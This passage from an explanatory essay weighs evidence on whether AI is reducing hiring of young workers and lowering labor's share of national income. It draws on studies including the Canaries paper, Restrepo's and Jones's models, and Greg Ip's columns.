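Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations into halves by sensitivity to interest rates, young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both. But the interest-rate data were less detailed than the exposure data and did not show whether young workers are more sensitive to rates than others.

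Their other test controls for shocks to each firm by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If higher interest rates lead a bank to cut all its hiring equally, the cut affects both its junior analysts and its junior security staff, so it doesn't change the gap between them. The more exposed workers still fell behind, so the decline can't be explained just by their working for firms that had a bad few years.

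The control cannot rule out a shock that affects some jobs within a firm more than others. A company that hired too many programmers during the pandemic might later stop hiring them while still recruiting warehouse staff. Expensive borrowing might lead it to cancel new software projects but keep its warehouses running. In both cases, employment in exposed jobs would fall relative to other jobs at the same firm even if AI had no effect. The economists acknowledge the problem of pandemic over-hiring, and they found similar results when they excluded computer occupations and technology firms. Over-hiring of programmers alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this check doesn't rule out similar over-hiring in other office jobs.

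With the firm-level control, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. This supports Ip's case on 2022 and 2023, but it also weakens the objection that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it, because by 2024 the models were better and more companies were using them.

The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which interest rates alone can't easily explain. But some delay is expected, because if employers cut hiring of 22-year-olds and keep it low, the smaller intakes take four years to fill the 22-to-25 age group. A slowdown that began in 2022 could therefore still have been shrinking the group in early 2026.

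The August update also reports new doubts about the results. After the economists improved how they process the payroll data, the estimates with the firm control still pointed the same way, but they depended more on the exact statistical method. The gaps are larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and some began before generative AI was in wide use. They also shrink when the economists account for education.

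The study is better evidence about young workers in jobs such as customer service than about why recent graduates are struggling, although people often cite it as evidence about graduates. In the 2025 version, young people's employment fell across occupations where most workers have degrees, with relatively little difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. The difference was clearer in occupations where few workers have degrees, and there it extended to workers up to age 40.

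### Other studies

Household surveys suggest AI has played a smaller role. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, compared unemployment among workers with different levels of exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.94 points for the least exposed. Unemployment among recent graduates rose whether or not they were in exposed occupations.

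That difference has since almost disappeared. *What is really happening to jobs*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), updated the calculation and found increases of 0.77 points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed. The comparison is also poorly suited to finding trouble among new graduates, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and so cannot classify those who have never worked.

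*Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compared young graduates with young people who had no degree. The graduates were in occupations much more exposed to AI, but unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. The institute concluded that AI was unlikely to be driving the weakness in the job market. But unemployment could have risen for different reasons in the two groups. A slower economy could have eliminated jobs in shops, restaurants and construction, where many young people without degrees work, while AI reduced openings in offices.

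Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied 22- to 25-year-olds in the summer of 2026, when AI was much more widely used at work. The group had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Their unemployment did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly faster than that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate still showed no significant increase. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in hiring, though a survey with so few young graduates could miss a moderate effect.

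Remote work is the main rival explanation besides the slowdown in hiring. New staff are harder to train from a distance, and a company that hires remotely can choose among experienced people across the country. Gaines reports that the New York Fed found companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that could be done remotely, and that remote work explained more of the rise in graduates' unemployment than AI did. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. But remote work is not the whole explanation, because in the Canaries data young workers in exposed jobs fell behind even in occupations that can't be done from home, such as bank teller.

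Evidence from companies that buy AI points in the opposite direction from the Canaries study. The payments firm Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 American firms. Those that spent most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. But fast-growing companies have more money for AI and more reason to hire, so the figure doesn't show that AI created the jobs. Ramp's customers also include an unusually large number of technology firms, as SIEPR points out.

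The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has published two different accounts of young workers' unemployment. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributed about a third of the rise to AI's effect on demand for labor. *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributed the problem to a labor market in which firms rarely hire or fire, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. The two accounts are compatible if AI is responsible for less than half of the problem.

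A 2026 review from Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. It warns that results can depend on how exposure is measured, and that the most exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much employers over-hired or how easily people can work from home. SIEPR is more willing to partly blame AI, especially from 2024. Its view fits the evidence better, because the gap has kept growing and is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Ip was right to doubt that AI caused the first fall in hiring. The case that AI has since made hiring worse is stronger now than when he wrote, but nobody has measured the effect reliably.

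### The loss of junior training

In his main columns on automation and AI, Ip does not address what happens to the supply of experienced workers if companies stop hiring beginners. Furman raises the problem using his own career as an example. In the 1990s he was a junior economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, where he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen with their speeches. He estimates that AI, directed by senior people, could now do 95 percent of that job. He also says that the work and their mentoring made him who he is.

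Furman later ran the council, a job he thinks AI could not do because it consists largely of meetings, testimony and briefing the president. He doesn't think seniority itself protects people, since some senior economists at the council spend most of their time on analysis that AI could do. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, may be safer because they run meetings and build support for policies. But if AI had replaced the junior economists at Furman's council in the 1990s, he would have missed the training that helped prepare him to lead it.

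The economist Kenneth Arrow argued sixty years ago that workers get better at their jobs by doing them, as Bove (2026) recounts in *A Nobel economist figured out 60 years ago that people learn best*. The August Canaries update suggests why this matters more with AI. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If AI makes practical experience more valuable while removing the jobs where people gain it, companies will eventually run short of experienced workers.

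Each company has a reason to leave training to others. Suppose a junior analyst costs $90,000 a year, including her manager's time, and produces routine work worth $80,000. Her employer loses $10,000 a year but may recover the money once she becomes more skilled. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, her work is worth only $5,000 to the employer, and training her costs $85,000 a year. A competitor can also hire her away as soon as she is trained. Training beginners now could be unprofitable for any one firm, even if every firm in the industry could need experienced analysts in ten years. Researchers at the Atlanta Fed concluded in May 2026 that employers will suffer too if they automate enough junior jobs, Bove reports.

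Claudia Sahm, who once worked for Furman at the council, disputes his willingness to replace its junior staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes her reply in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). Sahm argues that junior economists are often the best at noticing that something is wrong, because they haven't yet absorbed all the profession's assumptions. She recalls a council project on why nearly half of Americans could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. Nobody had a ready answer, and she kept thinking about the question until she ran the Federal Reserve survey behind the figure several years later. She agrees that AI can speed up the data work, but says that how much of a junior job to give it is a choice in job design.

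AI might also help beginners become useful sooner. SIEPR describes a study of a large call center where an AI assistant helped agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and 30 percent more if they were new or less skilled. Such a tool could make beginners more worth hiring. But in another study, less skilled business owners in Kenya earned lower profits with an AI adviser than without one, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, while better performers knew which suggestions to use.

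## Wages and the share of income going to workers

Even if everyone who wants a job has one, AI could leave workers with a smaller share of the economy's income. Ip discussed this problem in his column of 9 February 2026, *The Big Money in Today’s Economy Is Going to Capital, Not Labor*. The labor share is the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits. Ip measures it against gross domestic income, which also includes profits, rent, interest and some taxes. By his figures, the labor share fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7 percent to 11.7 percent.

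Axios valued the fall in workers' share of income at about $12,000 a year for the average American, Fortune (2026) reported. The estimate assumes the economy would have grown just as large if workers had kept their old share, which nobody can know.

Ip also reports that hourly wages have risen 3 percent since late 2019, after inflation, while profits have risen 43 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets hourly pay against total profits. More people were working in 2025 than in 2019, so total pay rose by more than 3 percent, though profits still grew much faster.

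Ip compares Nvidia, which designs the chips that run most AI, with the IBM of 1985, then the country's most valuable company. After inflation, Nvidia is nearly 20 times as valuable as IBM was and five times as profitable, but it has about a tenth as many employees. This is partly because Nvidia pays other companies, mostly in Asia, to make its chips, whereas IBM built many of its own machines. But when more of the country's profit goes to companies with small payrolls, workers' share of income falls even if no employer cuts anyone's pay.

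### How much of the fall came before AI

Most of the fall in the labor share, the share of income going to workers, came before ChatGPT was released. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers nonfarm businesses and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay, averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

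The two measures give different levels for the same period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a labor share of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026 in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, put employees' pay at 50.4 percent of gross domestic income in that quarter. Comparing an old figure from one series with a new figure from the other will therefore give the wrong size for the fall.

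Shareholders gained only part of what workers lost. By Ip's numbers, the labor share fell by 6.6 percentage points and the profit share rose by 4.7, so almost 2 points went elsewhere. Some income goes to the government through sales taxes and tariffs. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calculates that such taxes rose 87 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68 percent for wages and salaries. Gross income also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which takes up more of a company's revenue when the company relies on computers that last only a few years.

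The labor share has fallen faster since Ip's column. He put it at 51 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and the profit share at 12.1 percent, according to WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). By the third quarter the labor share was 49.6 percent, and 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The share fell 1.8 points in a year, more than a quarter of the decline over the previous 45 years, although the government often revises its quarterly figures.

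AI is one of several plausible causes of this latest drop. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind record profit margins mainly to ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Pay rose 2.6 percent in the second quarter, but oil prices had pushed up inflation, and Daco thinks real pay was flat or slightly down. He does think AI has concentrated profits in fewer companies. That would lower the labor share even if AI didn't take over anyone's work.

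### Restrepo's prediction

Ip reports that Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, predicts AI will further reduce the labor share, the share of income going to workers. Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu of MIT treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. When a machine takes over a task, the money that used to pay a worker for it goes to the machine's owner. New tasks for people raise the labor share, so it falls when automation outpaces the creation of these tasks.

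Suppose a market research report sells for $100, of which $60 is pay and $40 covers equipment and profit. AI takes over tasks that cost $20 in pay and does them for $5. If competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving, the price drops to $85 and pay is $40 of that, or 47 percent. If the firm keeps charging $100, pay is 40 percent. Now suppose demand is elastic enough that the lower price doubles sales. The firm's total pay rises by a third, because it sells twice as many reports with $40 of pay in each. That can save the jobs, but labor still gets only 47 percent of the revenue, down from 60 percent before AI.

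Restrepo has also worked out what would happen under artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can reason as well as people at everything. Ip quoted him in November 2025 as concluding that the labor share then "converges to zero", with most income going to the owners of computing power. This is because companies can keep building computers, while the number of workers grows slowly. Nobody would pay a person more than it cost to have a computer do the same work, so human pay would be capped while total output could keep growing.

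The share of income going to workers could fall close to zero without their pay falling. If workers earned $16 trillion of a $32 trillion national income, and national income then grew to $1,600 trillion while their pay stayed the same, their share would drop from 50 percent to 1 percent.

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, makes a similar forecast for the next few years because he argues that data centers crowd out investment that would employ more people. He doubts this will cause mass unemployment, but he expects wages to grow more slowly and thinks real wages could even fall. His argument depends on the data center boom continuing, unlike Restrepo's, which depends on what the software can do after the boom ends.

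### Rising pay with a falling share

Eighteen days after the column on capital and labor, Ip argued that technology makes some workers more productive and better paid. The two columns are compatible because labor's share of income falls whenever total pay grows more slowly than total income, which can happen even while employment and average pay rise.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
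| Workers | 100 | 105 | +5% |
| Average pay | $50,000 | $52,000 | +4% |
| Total pay | $5.00 million | $5.46 million | +9% |
| Total income | $10 million | $12 million | +20% |
| Labor share | 50% | 45.5% | −4.5 points |

Everything Ip says about jobs in his later column and about capital in his earlier one could be true of this economy. Income other than pay has grown by 31 percent. Whether the workers feel better off probably depends on whether they compare their pay with last year's or with what shareholders received.

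In the later column, Ip's evidence on pay comes from young computer science graduates, whom AI might seem most likely to hurt. In 2024 they earned 63 percent more than the typical young graduate, up from 47 percent in 2009. That premium should have shrunk if software that writes code had made their skills less valuable by then.

But the figures end in 2024, before AI agents could write whole programs, and mostly cover years before ChatGPT. They provide little evidence of what a computer science degree is worth to someone graduating in 2026. The premium can also rise because other graduates' pay has stagnated.

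A more serious problem is that the figures cover only graduates with jobs. If five of ten computer science graduates would earn $100,000 and the other five $60,000, their average is $80,000, a premium of 60 percent over a typical graduate's $50,000. If employers don't hire three of the $60,000 graduates, the average among the remaining seven is about $88,600 and the premium is 77 percent, though nobody has had a raise. Employment of young developers was already falling in 2023 and 2024, so this effect may have inflated Ip's figure. Although the premium is good evidence that employers still paid well for the young programmers they hired, it is a poor guide to how young programmers were doing as a group.

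### Cheaper goods and bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones thinks automation could raise the labor share. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that the outcome depends on how much better the machines are than the people they replace. When a machine does a task far more cheaply than people did, the product of that task becomes cheap, and people then spend most of their money on the tasks that still need human work, which he calls bottlenecks.

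His main example is corn. Combine harvesters have brought the farm price down to about 10 cents a pound, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4 because people still have to drive the trucks, stock the shelves and build the shops. Computing followed the same course. Computers are everywhere, but American companies' spending on computers and software peaks at about 4 percent of GDP.

A service with two steps, each costing $50 in pay, illustrates Jones's point. If AI takes over one step and does it for $45, the service costs $95 and workers get 53 percent of the price. If AI does that step for $1, the service costs $51 and workers get 98 percent. AI that is slightly cheaper than workers is therefore a bigger threat to them than AI that is vastly cheaper, provided people are still needed for the other step and customers can't do without it.

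The example also assumes that the owners of AI charge about what it costs them. If a company can do the first step for $1 but has no competitors, it can charge $45, and the workers' share returns to 53 percent. Nvidia's profits suggest that at least one part of the AI industry can charge far more than its costs. The labor share also fell after 2001 while computers kept getting cheaper, so cheap computing has not protected it so far.

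Jones's longer history is more encouraging. Farming employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the 1700s and employs less than 2 percent now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times what it was. He puts the labor share at about two-thirds, well above either official measure. Even if it had fallen to half over that period, pay per worker would still be almost 19 times as high as it was at the start.

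Jones accepts that many people could suffer during the transition. English farm laborers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took away their winter work, mostly in areas with little other work. He also agrees with Restrepo that if machines could do everything, with no bottlenecks left, workers would receive a vanishingly small share of income. The two economists differ mainly over whether that stage is near enough to plan for. Jones doubts that it is, partly because so much work is physical and people may not want robots to serve them.

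### Employers' bargaining power

The Economic Policy Institute blames weak wages on employers' power over workers, which it says governments have allowed to grow. It argues that since 1979, unions have declined, Congress has let the minimum wage lose value, and policymakers have tolerated long spells of high unemployment. Only the best-paid tenth of workers have seen their pay grow at close to the rate of productivity.

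The institute and economists who emphasize technology disagree because they have different views of how employers set pay. In a competitive market, an employer who pays a worker less than she is worth loses her to a rival, so a large change in wages must come from a change in the demand for her skills or the supply of them. The institute thinks this is unrealistic because changing jobs is hard. A worker may have to find new child care, switch health insurance and put up with a longer commute, so her employer can pay her less.

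Suppose a worker produces $40 of value an hour and a rival would pay her all of it, but moving would cost her the equivalent of $6 an hour. Her employer can keep her for $34. AI software then raises her output to $50, and whether her pay rises depends on competition for workers. If rivals have the same software and want staff, they will offer up to $50, and her employer has to pay $44. If nobody else is hiring, her employer can go on paying $34 and keep the whole gain, and her share of what she produces falls from 85 percent to 68 percent.

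The institute's best evidence that rapid technological change need not hold wages down is the late 1990s. The internet was spreading and productivity was growing fast, but unemployment was very low and most workers got healthy raises. AI may not have the same effects as the internet, which took over far fewer of the tasks people did at work.

Unemployment is low again in 2026, yet the labor share is at a record low. The institute's argument can partly explain this, because companies are hiring so little that employees have few outside offers to bargain with. It also explains the decades of weak pay before ChatGPT better than AI can. But bargaining power alone will not determine what happens next. If Restrepo is right about the technology, a union could win its members a larger part of the gains while having fewer and fewer tasks to bargain over.

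### A "joyless" revolution

In a November 2025 column, three months before he wrote about capital and labor, Ip called AI a "joyless" technology revolution and asked why a boom that was making the country richer had made so few people happy. PJ Media's *AI May Be Making Some of Us Rich* quotes the column at length. In 1995, 72 percent of Americans told pollsters they were comfortable with new technology. In 2025, 31 percent said they were comfortable with AI. The questions were different, and someone who likes new technology in general can still dislike one kind of it, but the gap is so wide that wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

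Ip's explanation in November was fear of the future. People have long accepted that machines make some jobs obsolete, he wrote, but AI might make people themselves obsolete. He quoted Goldman Sachs economists describing a future in which knowledge work no longer needs human input, along with Restrepo's forecast of a labor share near zero. He called these "the optimistic scenarios". Peter Atwater, a lecturer at the College of William and Mary, finds that his students become less comfortable with AI the more they learn about it.

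In February, Ip linked the gloom to workers already missing out on income, because most of the gains from economic growth were going to shareholders. A June CBS News report, *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*, made the same connection. Labor's falling share of income can explain why people are unhappy about the economy in general, but not why they single out AI, since most of the fall came earlier. Fear of being replaced explains the dislike of AI better, and it can spread before anyone has lost a job. If Ip is right that mass unemployment is unlikely, the fear he described in November is largely mistaken, but the complaint he described in February would remain even if everyone had work.
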